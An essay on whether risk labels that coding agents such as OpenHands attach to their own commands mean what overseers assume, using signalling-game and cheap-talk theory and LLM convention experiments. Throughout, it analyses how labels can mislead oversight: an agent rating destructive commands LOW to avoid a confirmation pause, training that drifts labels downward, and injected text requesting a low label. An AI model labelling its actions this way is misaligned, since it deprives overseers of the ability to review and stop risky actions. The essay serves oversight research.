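# Whether the labels an AI system gives its own work mean what its overseers think

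## What a risk label is supposed to tell an overseer

AI systems increasingly classify their own work as they produce it. A coding assistant marks a command as low, medium or high risk before running it; another system tags its answer with a category, or attaches an admission that part of the answer is faulty. A *label* is a word or tag from a small set that an AI system attaches to its own action or output. The *overseer* is the person or program that reads the label and decides what to do about it. Overseers rely on labels because they cannot inspect everything. An agent may run several hundred commands in an afternoon, and an engineer can save time by looking only at the ones marked HIGH. This works only if the system marks roughly the commands the engineer would want to see, and keeps doing so after the developers retrain it. Both conditions are hard to confirm because the label looks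 the same whether or not they hold.

The AI systems discussed here run on language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its parameters. Developers set these by *training* the model, which means running it on text, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. They then steer the finished model with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's request. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agent* as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model, including the loop that keeps it working, the tools it can call, and the safety controls. A label is only a word the model outputs until the harness uses it to stop a command or let it through.

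### One command through OpenHands

OpenHands is an open-source agent for software development. Its developers, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describe in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* how two components handle risk. A security analyser rates the risk of each *tool call* (the model's structured request to run a command, edit a file and so on) as low, medium, high or unknown. A confirmation policy then determines whether the user has to approve the action. The definitions in the table below come from OpenHands' guide for developers, *Security & Action Confirmation*, and the typical cases come from *Security*, a companion page on the architecture. The last column shows what happens under the default settings.

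| Level | Definition | Typical cases | By default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | "Safe operations with minimal security impact" | Reading files, listing a directory, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | "Moderate security impact, review recommended" | Editing or creating files, calls to outside services | Runs |
| HIGH | "Significant security impact, requires confirmation" | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for approval |
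| UNKNOWN | "Risk level could not be determined" | Complex commands, ambiguous operations | Waits for approval |

Suppose, to use the developers' own example, that partway through a task the model generates `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, a command that deletes a folder of temporary files. The harness has added a required `security_risk` field to the tool call's format, so the model outputs the word HIGH along with the command. The harness copies that word into its record of the action, and the default analyser returns it from there without examining the command. According to one line of the guide, the analyser uses a separate language model, but according to the architecture page it makes no additional model call, and in the OpenHands code reference it passes on whatever level the model set.

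The policy then compares the level with a threshold, HIGH by default, and requires approval for any action at or above it. The agent pauses in a state called WAITING_FOR_CONFIRMATION. In the guide's sample program, the user sees a notice that the action is high risk, the model's own summary of the action if it supplied one, and the first hundred characters of the action. The user then types yes or no. If the answer is no, the agent may look for a safer route. If the model had output MEDIUM, the agent would have deleted the folder without telling anyone.

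UNKNOWN is outside the scale. Ranking it against another level produces an error, so a separate setting governs it, and by default the user has to approve. The developers' reason is that UNKNOWN means "I don't know," not "safe". The user can't tell from the label whether the model left the field empty, the developer installed an analyser that returns UNKNOWN for everything without performing any analysis, or the command was too complex to classify.

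Some other coding agents give the rating to a second model. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's agent, has a reviewer that reassesses the exact planned action against a written policy and treats a timeout or a garbled verdict as a refusal. Mistral's agent Vibe has a similar option in which a model classifies each call. Calls it classifies as safe run immediately, and the user has to confirm when the classifier cannot reach a verdict. Using a second model removes the worry that the acting model will rate its own commands leniently to continue the task, but it leaves open whether "safe" means what overseers think it means, as with LOW from the acting model.

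### Definition, use and uptake

Someone who asks what HIGH means in a system like OpenHands may be asking about its stated definition, its use or its uptake. The *stated definition* is the meaning that the documentation or the prompt gives the label. The *use* is the set of conditions under which the system actually emits it. The *uptake* is what the overseer infers from the label and does because of it. Wang and colleagues deliberately separated rating from enforcement so that a developer can replace either the analyser or the policy without changing the other. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the label's meaning especially important, because the function that determines whether to ask the user takes the risk level as its only input.

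In one of the guide's own sample programs, the use of a label doesn't match its definition. The program tells the agent to print "hello world" and, in capitals, to mark this as a high-risk action. The developers only needed a confirmation prompt to appear on demand. But a model that complies labels a harmless action HIGH, so HIGH can now also mean that somebody requested the label. A hostile web page that the agent reads while working could request LOW in the same way.

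The definition of MEDIUM recommends a review, but no review takes place under the default settings because the policy treats MEDIUM exactly as it treats LOW. The three levels therefore lead to only two outcomes. A stricter developer can lower the threshold to MEDIUM, and the same label from the same model then stops the agent.

A model may use a label differently from how its overseer understands it. For example, an engineer might learn the levels from the architecture page, where deleting files is HIGH. A colleague then replaces the agent's security policy, the guidance that OpenHands inserts into the system prompt, with the sample alternative from the guide. This version reserves HIGH for network access, system modifications and data extraction, puts "file modifications" under MEDIUM, and does not mention deletion. The model may now reasonably mark a deletion MEDIUM, while the engineer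 still takes MEDIUM to mean that no files were deleted.

The guide includes a short custom analyser that contains no language model, and anyone can see exactly how it uses its labels. It returns HIGH if the text of the action contains `rm -rf`, `sudo` or `chmod 777`, MEDIUM if it contains `curl`, `wget` or `git clone`, and LOW otherwise. It therefore labels `rm notes.txt` LOW, although the architecture page lists file deletion under HIGH, and it labels a harmless command that only prints the characters `rm -rf` HIGH. Its labels can be too low or too high by the stated definition, but nobody would call the program dishonest or confused. A language model also has its own use of the labels, but nobody can determine it by inspecting the parameters, so overseers have to infer it from the labels the model produces.

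OpenHands also offers a more careful set of fixed rules and recommends combining them with the model's rating, because outsiders can manipulate the model. The combined analyser keeps the highest level that any of its parts returns, so if the rules give HIGH and the model gives LOW, the result is HIGH. This protects against dangerous commands that match a known pattern, but it does less against unfamiliar ones, where the model's label may be all there is. It also changes the meaning of HIGH again, to "at least one of several analysers returned HIGH". Another option converts a violation score from the company Gray Swan into the same levels by numerical cut-offs, and the engineer at the prompt sees the same word, HIGH, whichever method produced it.

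### Why one wrong label settles so little

Suppose an agent deletes a folder called `old_exports`, which holds the only copy of a customer's records, and labels the command LOW. The label is wrong by the stated definition, but that doesn't mean the model uses LOW in a different sense from its overseers.

A LOW label on a destructive command might be wrong for either of two reasons. The model may label every command LOW if it stays inside the project folder, whatever the command destroys. In that case the label has the wrong *meaning*, even though the model applied its own rule correctly. Or the model may follow the documented rule but not know that the folder had no backup, because nothing in the files it had read showed this. Then the problem is *accuracy*, because the label has the right meaning but is mistaken in this case.

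*Calibration* is a property of many labels together. A label that expresses a likelihood is well calibrated if the event happens about as often as the label implies. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) contains a rubric with such labels for grading agents' tool calls. They run from Certain No Risk, meaning an almost zero probability of a risky outcome, through Possible and Likely Mild Risk to Possible and Likely Severe Risk. If one in ten calls marked Certain No Risk did harm, the grader would be badly calibrated, even if everyone agreed on what the words meant. OpenHands' levels carry no probabilities, so nobody can compute their calibration until someone specifies how often a LOW action may do damage. The rubric also converts its labels to scores, and it gives a 1 to both Likely Mild Risk and Possible Severe Risk, so the scores alone don't distinguish a likely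 minor harm from a less likely serious one.

The last question is whether the label is *honest*. A label is dishonest when it contradicts information that the system has and relies on elsewhere, and the system emits it partly because of its effect on the overseer. This definition doesn't depend on whether AI systems have beliefs. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through the problem before answering. If the chain of thought for the deletion noted that no backup existed and that HIGH would cause a pause, and the system then chose LOW, it would be natural to call the label dishonest. But the system can use LOW to deceive an engineer only if both take it to mean low risk, so in this one respect the engineer understands a lying system better than one that follows a private rule.

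The single LOW on `old_exports` fits all of these accounts, but they predict different results in other cases, and tests of meaning use those differences. If testers give the model the missing fact, a mistaken label should change to HIGH, whereas a label governed by "stays inside the project folder" should remain LOW. If they remove the pause that follows HIGH, a dishonest label should change but an honest mistake should not. Miscalibration appears only in a count over many actions. More than one account can be true at once, which makes the diagnosis harder.

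The philosopher Donald Davidson described the same difficulty in ordinary speech. In his example, a companion watches a ketch sail by and admires the handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the smaller mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson thought the second more plausible if the companion has good eyesight and a clear view. Deciding between the two depends on everything else one knows about the companion. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Davidson the general view that ascribing a single belief to a person makes sense only against a wide background of other beliefs.

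Davidson argued that to interpret anyone at all, we have to count them right about most things, so we need not worry about misunderstanding them wholesale. This offers little reassurance about risk labels. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so a model that marked every command LOW would agree with its overseers nearly all the time. Overseers would learn nothing from that agreement about how the model labels dangerous commands, which are the reason for having labels.

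### How a label comes to fail

The simplest possibility is that the label never had the meaning its overseers assumed. OpenHands defines its risk labels in a few lines of the model's system prompt, which any developer can replace. The model's use of HIGH otherwise depends on its training text, where "high risk" is also used about insurance and mountaineering. From the first day, the model could follow a rule that nobody intended, such as "contains an alarming word", and still agree with the definition on every command that anyone checked. Signalling games model how a signal acquires a shared meaning when one party sees the situation and the other sees only the signal.

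A label can also lose a meaning it once had. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by strengthening outputs that receive a higher reward, which is a numerical score given, for example, for completing a task. Suppose a developer trains an agent this way with the confirmation policy switched on, and a run that stops to wait for approval is scored as incomplete. The model then gets a higher reward for marking a command MEDIUM than for marking the same command HIGH. This kind of training could gradually push the labels downwards even though the definition in the prompt did not change.

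In other cases, a label has no settled meaning because the boundary between risk levels is unclear. OpenHands lists "system commands" under HIGH and file editing under MEDIUM, and installing a software package involves both, because it writes files and may run a stranger's code. The sample alternative policy puts package installation under MEDIUM. Without such a rule, two careful engineers could disagree about the right label, and it would be hard to call either answer from the model wrong.

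Finally, people may start to respond to the label differently while the model keeps using it as before. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. If people come to approve by habit, a prompt that once made them stop and read no longer does, and its uptake has changed with no change in the model. The 93% figure does not prove that this has happened, because a rate that high could come from inattentive reviewers or from attentive ones whose agent seldom proposes anything dangerous. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, an automatic reviewer, which cannot get bored, approved 713 of the 720 actions that reached it, about 99%.

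## How a signal comes to have a meaning by convention

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest model of how a word like HIGH could acquire a shared meaning. In the *signalling game* of his book *Convention* (1969), a sender sees which of two states the world is in. A receiver cannot see the state but has to choose between two acts, each of which is right in one state and wrong in the other. The sender picks one of two signals, and the receiver sees only that signal. Both players earn 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. (The next section drops that assumption.)

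For a coding agent, the states might be "this command is safe" and "this command is dangerous". The signals might be LOW and HIGH, and the acts might be letting the command run and stopping it. At the start the signals mean nothing. The sender has a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver has a rule that assigns an act to each signal. According to *Communication and Representation* (2020), the two rules together determine which act follows each state, and the payoffs depend only on which act follows which state. The table shows the average payoff of every combination of rules when the two states are equally likely. The numbers come from Huttegger's *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007), with risk labels in place of his abstract signals.

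| Sender's rule | Run on LOW, stop on HIGH | Stop on LOW, run on HIGH | Always run | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW if safe, HIGH if dangerous | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| HIGH if safe, LOW if dangerous | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always LOW | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always HIGH | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two combinations always succeed. Lewis called them *signalling systems*. In each, the sender uses a different signal for each state, and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act. One of them uses LOW for danger, and it works as well as the familiar code if both players use it. An overseer who uses one code to read an agent that uses the other gets every case wrong. In the bottom two rows the sender is *pooling*, which means sending the same signal in different states, so the receiver can only guess.

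For Lewis, a regularity is a convention if everyone has an interest in following it and some other regularity could have done the same job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, which is a convention, while eating and sleeping are not. Huttegger translates the idea into game theory. A *strict Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. A population has a convention if everyone in it follows one strict equilibrium of a game that has at least two. In Lewis's game, the only strict equilibria are the two signalling systems. If the agent marks everything LOW and the overseer lets everything run, they are not in a strict equilibrium, because either could change strategy alone and lose nothing.

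Lewis was answering W. V. Quine, who had argued that conventions cannot explain meaning, because people set up conventions by agreement and need a language to agree in. Lewis thought that a convention could start without agreement if one option stood out, or was *salient*. For example, someone who finds a patch of quicksand can warn later travellers by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. The convention then lasts because the players have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, which means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

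Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, thinks both parts of this answer assume too much. People may need to communicate already before they can have common knowledge of each other's reasoning, and a scarecrow can warn a traveller only if the traveller already sees it as standing for a person. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden have defended Lewis by deriving common knowledge from shared background information and shared standards of inference, but Huttegger asks where the players got those. A label like HIGH, like the scarecrow, starts with a recognizable meaning, because the model and the engineer both use English. This may explain how the label comes to be used, but it doesn't explain why that use persists.

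### Conventions that nobody agreed on

Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his book *Signals* (2010), does without rational players. He imagines large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random, each following a fixed strategy. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other people copy them. The standard equation for this process is the *replicator dynamics*. If x_i is the share of senders who use strategy i, W(S_i) is what that strategy earns on average, and W(S) is the average over all senders, then

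dx_i/dt = x_i [W(S_i) − W(S)]

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Receivers follow an equation of the same form.

Suppose 60% of senders use HIGH for danger, 40% use the opposite code, and the receivers are evenly split between the two. All senders earn 0.5. But receivers who stop at HIGH earn 0.6, while those who stop at LOW earn 0.4, so the first group grows. Once most receivers stop at HIGH, senders who use HIGH for danger also earn more, and the lead grows until nearly everyone uses the same code. If the 60% had started with the opposite code, LOW would have ended up meaning danger.

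Pooling cannot last in this version of the game. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues' *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (2009) considers a population in which everyone pools and earns ½. If a few senders start to distinguish the states and a few receivers respond correctly, these newcomers still earn ½ against everyone else but earn 1 with each other, so they spread. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture leads to a signalling system. In simulated populations of 1,000, more than 98% of runs ended in one.

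A single pair of players can also arrive at a signalling system by simple reinforcement. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one LOW ball and one HIGH ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one "run" ball and one "stop" ball. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back, and after a success each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. If a dangerous command leads to HIGH and then to a stop in the first round, the sender's chance of marking the next dangerous command HIGH and the receiver's chance of stopping at HIGH both rise from ½ to ⅔. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* reports that, with two states, this kind of learning always approached a signalling system, and Huttegger and colleagues cite a proof that it does so with probability one if the states are equally likely.

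Reinforcement learning for language models is far more complicated, and the model already knows a great deal of English when it starts. But it, too, can learn only from the cases that come up in training, so the frequency of each kind of case matters.

### When danger is rare

Suppose that 2% of an agent's commands are dangerous. If the agent marks every command LOW and the overseer lets them all run, they handle 98% of commands correctly. Perfect labels would add only two percentage points, and only if the agent marked dangerous commands HIGH and the overseer stopped commands with that label. If just one party made its change, the same commands would still run.

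This exact arrangement is fragile, because a few agents that label correctly and a few overseers who listen to them would do better than everyone else. Skyrms shows that pooling is much more robust when both signals are in use but neither means anything. In his example, one state occurs 90% of the time, half the senders always send signal 1, the other half always send signal 2, and the receivers ignore the signals and earn 0.9. A receiver who starts to act on the signals earns only 0.5.

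Overseers have less reason to stop at HIGH when only 2% of commands are dangerous. If an agent marks everything HIGH, an overseer who stops at HIGH is right 2% of the time, while one who ignores the label is right 98% of the time, so stopping loses 0.96 per command. If the agent labels correctly, stopping gains only 0.02. Stopping at HIGH is therefore worthwhile only if agents that label correctly outnumber those that mark everything HIGH by more than 48 to 1. Otherwise overseers learn to ignore HIGH, and once they all ignore it, agents gain nothing by using it correctly.

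Huttegger proved that whenever the two states have unequal probabilities, a significant share of starting points never reaches a signalling system. His simulations suggest that this share is nearly half when one state is almost certain.

Continued experimentation can free the players from pooling. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, add a small, constant supply of random strategies to the replicator dynamics, at a rate ε among senders and δ among receivers. If the more common state has probability p, pooling is stable when

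δ/ε < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²)

If senders and receivers experiment equally often, pooling becomes stable once p passes about 0.79. At p = 0.98, overseers would have to experiment about 1.92 times as often as agents to make pooling unstable. An overseer could experiment by occasionally stopping at a label that they normally let pass.

So far every mistake has been equally bad. Hofbauer and Huttegger also allow each state a weight that combines its probability with its importance. If a missed danger counts 49 times as heavily as a needless stop, the dangerous state has a weight of 0.02 × 49 = 0.98, and the safe state has the same weight, 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The game then has the same payoffs as the one in the table, apart from scale. Letting everything run or stopping everything yields only half the payoff of perfect labels, and almost all starting points lead to a signalling system. If both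 sides also experiment a little, and equally often, a weight of about 13 is enough, because it brings the safe state's share of the total below 0.79. Skyrms makes the same point about predators, which may be rare but are very dangerous to ignore.

The extra weight has to be part of whatever drives the learning. An engineer may regard losing a customer database as a thousand times worse than a needless pause. But if the training reward counts every mislabelled command as one error, the model is still learning in a game where labelling every command LOW scores 98%.

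### Three levels instead of two

With three or more states, even if all are equally common, learning can get stuck in *partial pooling*, where some but not all of the states share a signal. Suppose agents issue harmless, doubtful and dangerous commands, which overseers should run, review and stop, respectively. The agents mark both harmless and doubtful commands LOW, and use MEDIUM and HIGH interchangeably for dangerous ones. The overseers stop commands marked MEDIUM or HIGH. Half of them run commands marked LOW, and the other half review them. They handle all of the dangerous commands and half of the others correctly, or two-thirds overall.

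An agent that tried to improve on this by using MEDIUM for doubtful commands would do worse, because it would meet overseers who stop at MEDIUM, and its success rate would drop from two-thirds to a half. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues, about 4.7% of starting points led to partial pooling, and proofs confirm that the simulations had not merely slowed down near it. The success rate can be even lower with more states. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe arrangements of this kind in which the players succeed in only 2 out of n equally likely states, which would be 20% of the time with ten states.

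Real populations are finite, and in small ones chance can eliminate a useful strategy before it spreads. Huttegger and colleagues simulated this for three states, with and without a small probability that an individual adopts a random strategy instead of copying a successful one. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a signalling system or close to one.

| Senders and receivers (each) | No random strategies | 1% random | 5% random |
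|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Random strategies help a population find a good code, but they also cause mistakes after it has found one. In the successful runs, the average payoff was about 0.98 with 1% random strategies and about 0.90 with 5%.

In finite populations, only one side has to treat two cases alike, for instance when receivers respond to two different signals with the same act. OpenHands' default policy does this by letting both LOW and MEDIUM commands run. The developers chose that policy deliberately, but under it, training a model only on whether the harness stopped its commands would not reward the model for keeping the two labels distinct.

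### Information and meaning

Elsewhere in *Signals*, Skyrms measures how much a signal conveys even when the code is imperfect. He compares the probability of a state given the signal with its probability beforehand:

informational content = log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

A signal has one such value, in bits, for each state. If 2% of commands are dangerous and the labels are perfect, HIGH raises the probability of danger from 0.02 to 1, a factor of 50, which gives log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. LOW raises the probability of safety from 0.98 to 1, which gives about 0.03 bits. If the agent marks everything LOW, no probability changes and the label's content is zero. The section on testing applies this measure to labels.

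A common objection to treating information as meaning is that a meaningful signal can be false, while information in this sense cannot. Suppose half the commands an agent marks HIGH are dangerous. HIGH then carries the information that a command is 25 times as likely as usual to be dangerous, which is correct even when the command is harmless. But an engineer who inspected the harmless command would say the label was wrong.

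Skyrms can reply that a signal misinforms when it lowers the probability of the actual state. On the harmless command, HIGH lowers the probability of safety from 0.98 to 0.5, so it misinforms on that occasion although it is informative in general. This reply allows for error, but it measures error against the label's use, so it can't show when that use has departed from the stated definition. Showing that also requires knowing what the label is for, so some philosophers add a *functional content*, which depends on the state that explains why responding to the signal in a certain way has been beneficial.

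Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, argue that Skyrms reversed Lewis's emphasis. By their count, "coordination" appears 138 times in Lewis's book and 7 times in Skyrms's, while "information" appears 11 times in Lewis's and 358 times in Skyrms's. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes agents in separate environments that share little except the signal and the reward, and that can learn to coordinate while interpreting the signals differently. An agent and its overseer could likewise work together smoothly for some time before a difference in how they interpret the signals matters.

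### "This is dangerous" and "stop and ask"

HIGH could report that a command is dangerous, or it could instruct the overseer to stop and look. The difference doesn't matter in practice in Lewis's two-state game, because the receiver should stop in exactly one state. Lewis distinguished reports from instructions by which player has to deliberate. A signal is a report if the sender follows a fixed rule and the receiver works out what to do, and an instruction if the sender works out what should be done and the receiver complies. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that simple signals often do both at once, and called such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations. OpenHands' definition of HIGH does both, since "significant security impact" is a report and "requires confirmation" is an instruction. Under the default settings, OpenHands' four labels make four different reports but amount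 to only two different instructions.

The two readings can also lead to different labels. Suppose a team has told its agent to ask before deleting anything, and the agent is about to delete a scratch file it just created. The agent should stop and ask, even though the deletion isn't dangerous. Or suppose the user has already approved a risky change to a database. The change is still dangerous, but the agent no longer needs to ask. A model that uses HIGH as a command would mark the deletion HIGH and the database change LOW, and a model that uses it as a report would do the opposite.

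Whether commands or reports are better depends on the overseer. A program that only decides when to pause can manage with commands. Someone who counts HIGH labels to measure how much dangerous work an agent does needs reports. So does an engineer who wants to combine the label with something the agent doesn't know, such as that last night's backup failed. Reports also remain useful if the developer changes the policy, but commands based on the old policy may no longer be appropriate.

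### Language models that settle on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models form conventions without being told to (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025). They used a *naming game*, in which two agents each choose a name and score if the names match. A typical population had 24 copies of one model, and each name was one of ten letters of the alphabet. In each interaction the program picked two agents at random, gave each 100 points if their names matched, and took 50 from each if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population.

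For each of the four models, which date from 2023 and 2024, the agents all came to give the same letter. Three of the models got there by round 15, and Llama-2-70b-Chat took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

When Llama-3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, M won in all 40 runs, even though an agent with no history chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced M's success to how the agents responded to their history. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this one add up as agents meet others with longer histories. Testing the agents one at a time before they interacted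 would have shown no preference.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the result may be trivial. They argued that the simulation makes agents keep the last name that matched, so further matches are expected. They also suspected that the models knew the game from their training data. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that repeating a successful choice would make consensus harder in a population, because different pairs would settle on different names. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, every answer was one player. This is a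 good reply about the group's behaviour, but the agents may still have learned their individual habits from the literature. The origin of those habits hardly matters to overseers if deployed agents have them too.

A more serious limitation of the naming game as a model of risk labels is that the names don't report anything. Two agents that always say M get full marks, which is like counting HIGH on everything as a perfect use of risk labels. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) comes closer to Lewis's game. A sender sees which of several candidates is the target and sends a signal, and a receiver has to identify the target. Both are copies of gpt-5.4-mini, and no signal has an agreed meaning in advance. Agents that kept a private notebook benefited from having more signals than they needed. Agents that could see only a window of recent rounds did best with a moderate number of signals and got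 worse when there were too many to keep track of.

Group size also affects how arbitrary a convention is. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a follow-up in which simulated agents chose words with probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain population size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word, even though a second word would have served equally well, as Lewis's definition requires.

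Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established name. They started with a population that had agreed on Q or M and added *committed* agents, which always gave the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. The "strong" name is M, which tended to win when a population started with no established name.

| Model | Population | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
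|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. A newer paper, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), tested twelve models and estimated the threshold for seven of them. None of the seven estimates fell in the human range of 21 to 25%. In one run, six committed agents promoted an alternative to a name that all 24 agents had shared, and after 162 interactions the alternative had completely replaced the shared name.

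## Labels when the sender's incentives differ from the overseer's

In Lewis's game, the agent and its overseer earned the same payoff from every decision. But a coding agent that scores points for finishing tasks does better if the overseer thinks a risky command is slightly safer than it is. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests only partly match the receiver's. They modelled *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff or bind anyone, which describes risk labels unless someone penalises false ones.

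### A sender who wants every risk read 0.05 lower

In a simple model, the risk of a command is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent sees t, but the overseer sees only the label. The overseer uses the label to choose an estimate a of the risk, which might determine how closely it inspects the command. The overseer's loss is (a − t)², and the agent's loss is (a − (t − b))², where b is the agent's *bias*. With b = 0.05, the agent does best if the overseer estimates the risk as 0.55 when it is 0.60.

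The agent cannot simply report the number. If the overseer believed the reports, the agent would report 0.55 when the number was 0.60. An overseer who noticed this would add 0.05 to every report, the agent would then subtract 0.10 from the true number, and so on.

Coarse labels can remain informative because they make small lies impossible. Suppose LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH each initially cover a third of the scale, and the overseer reads each label as the midpoint of its range. For a command of risk 0.35, the agent would like a reading of 0.30. The overseer reads LOW as 0.167 and MEDIUM as 0.5, so the agent uses LOW, which is closer. The overseer learns that LOW now includes higher risks and raises its reading of LOW, which moves the agent's best cut-off again. The adjustments shrink until neither side can gain by changing.

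At that point, the agent must be indifferent between two neighbouring labels when the risk lies exactly on the boundary between them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the boundaries from this condition for a sender with an upward bias, and the same derivation works in reverse here. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are successive boundaries, the overseer reads the lower label as (t₁ + t₂)/2 and the upper one as (t₂ + t₃)/2. The agent's preferred reading at t₂ has to lie halfway between them:

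t₂ − b = ½ [(t₁ + t₂)/2 + (t₂ + t₃)/2]

This rearranges to

t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) − 4b

Each label therefore covers 4b, or 0.2, less of the scale than the label below it. If LOW has width w, then w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.533.

| Label | Risks it covers | Width | Overseer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 0 to 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.267 |
| MEDIUM | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.700 |
| HIGH | 0.867 to 1 | 0.133 | 0.933 |

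At the first boundary, the agent would prefer a reading of 0.483, which is 0.217 from both LOW's 0.267 and MEDIUM's 0.700. A fourth label is impossible because the widths would have to be 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05.

N labels can convey different levels of risk only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the agent's bias. Ten labels require a bias below about 0.006, three require one below 0.083, and two require one below 0.25. With two labels, the upper one covers a range of width ½ − 2b, which shrinks to zero at a bias of 0.25. At or above that bias, the agent uses one label for everything or uses several without regard to risk. Economists call this *babbling*, and it is also an equilibrium at smaller biases, as pooling was in Lewis's game.

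The three labels in the table still remove 81% of the overseer's expected squared error, compared with 89% for three equal ranges. Wolitzky shows that, with these payoffs, both sides prefer whichever code leaves the overseer with smaller errors. The agent would therefore gain if it could bind itself to equal ranges, but nothing stops it from choosing a label that favors it the next time it reports.

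In this equilibrium, the overseer knows that LOW extends past the middle of the scale and interprets it accordingly, so nobody is deceived. But an engineer who learned the labels from documentation that defines LOW as the bottom third of the scale would take it to mean a risk of about 0.17, when the average is 0.27 and some LOW commands have a risk above 0.5.

### When the overseer can only say yes or no

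In the model, the overseer can choose from a continuous range of responses. Many harnesses can only run a command or stop it, and an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may do better whenever the command runs, however dangerous it is. Wolitzky notes that if the receiver has only two actions and the sender always prefers the same one, every equilibrium is uninformative. The agent would send whichever label got its commands run, so the overseer could learn nothing from the label.

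A sender can credibly compare two items even when its rating of each one isn't credible. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants to sell either good, so the buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔. Likewise, an overseer with time to inspect exactly one of two commands could ask the agent which is riskier. If both inspections would be equally bad for the agent, it has no reason to misrank the commands.

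A second rater may also help. Suppose two agents rate the same command, and the harness cancels the whole task whenever their ratings differ. If cancellation is the outcome both agents like least, then it is an equilibrium for both to rate honestly, but also for both to rate every command LOW.

### What a trained model "wants"

A trained model can have a bias of 0.05 without having any desires, because the bias describes the reward used in training. If that reward was highest when the overseer's reading was 0.05 too low, training strengthened the labels that produced such readings. The developer may not have intended this, and the model may contain no representation of the overseer.

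Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, used a simple learning program as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. For each state and message, the program keeps a running estimate of the payoff from sending that message in that state, and it sends messages with higher estimates more often. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds as well as possible. When the sender and receiver had the same incentives, the learned codes delivered at least 98% of the available benefit in simulations with 21 states, even when the sender began by choosing messages at random.

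Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender is biased, no code is stable, including the ones that Crawford and Sobel identified. If we apply their simulations to an agent that benefits when risk is read as lower, the sender uses one message for all risks below a threshold. Above it, nearly every risk level has its own message, but the messages keep changing because the sender gains at each level by using the message for the level just below. Both sides still did better than in the best fixed equilibrium. Overseers would benefit only if they kept up with the changes, since someone reading today's messages by last month's code would be wrong much of the time. The simulated sender also had as many messages as there were states, and a fixed set of three labels leaves less room for such cycles.

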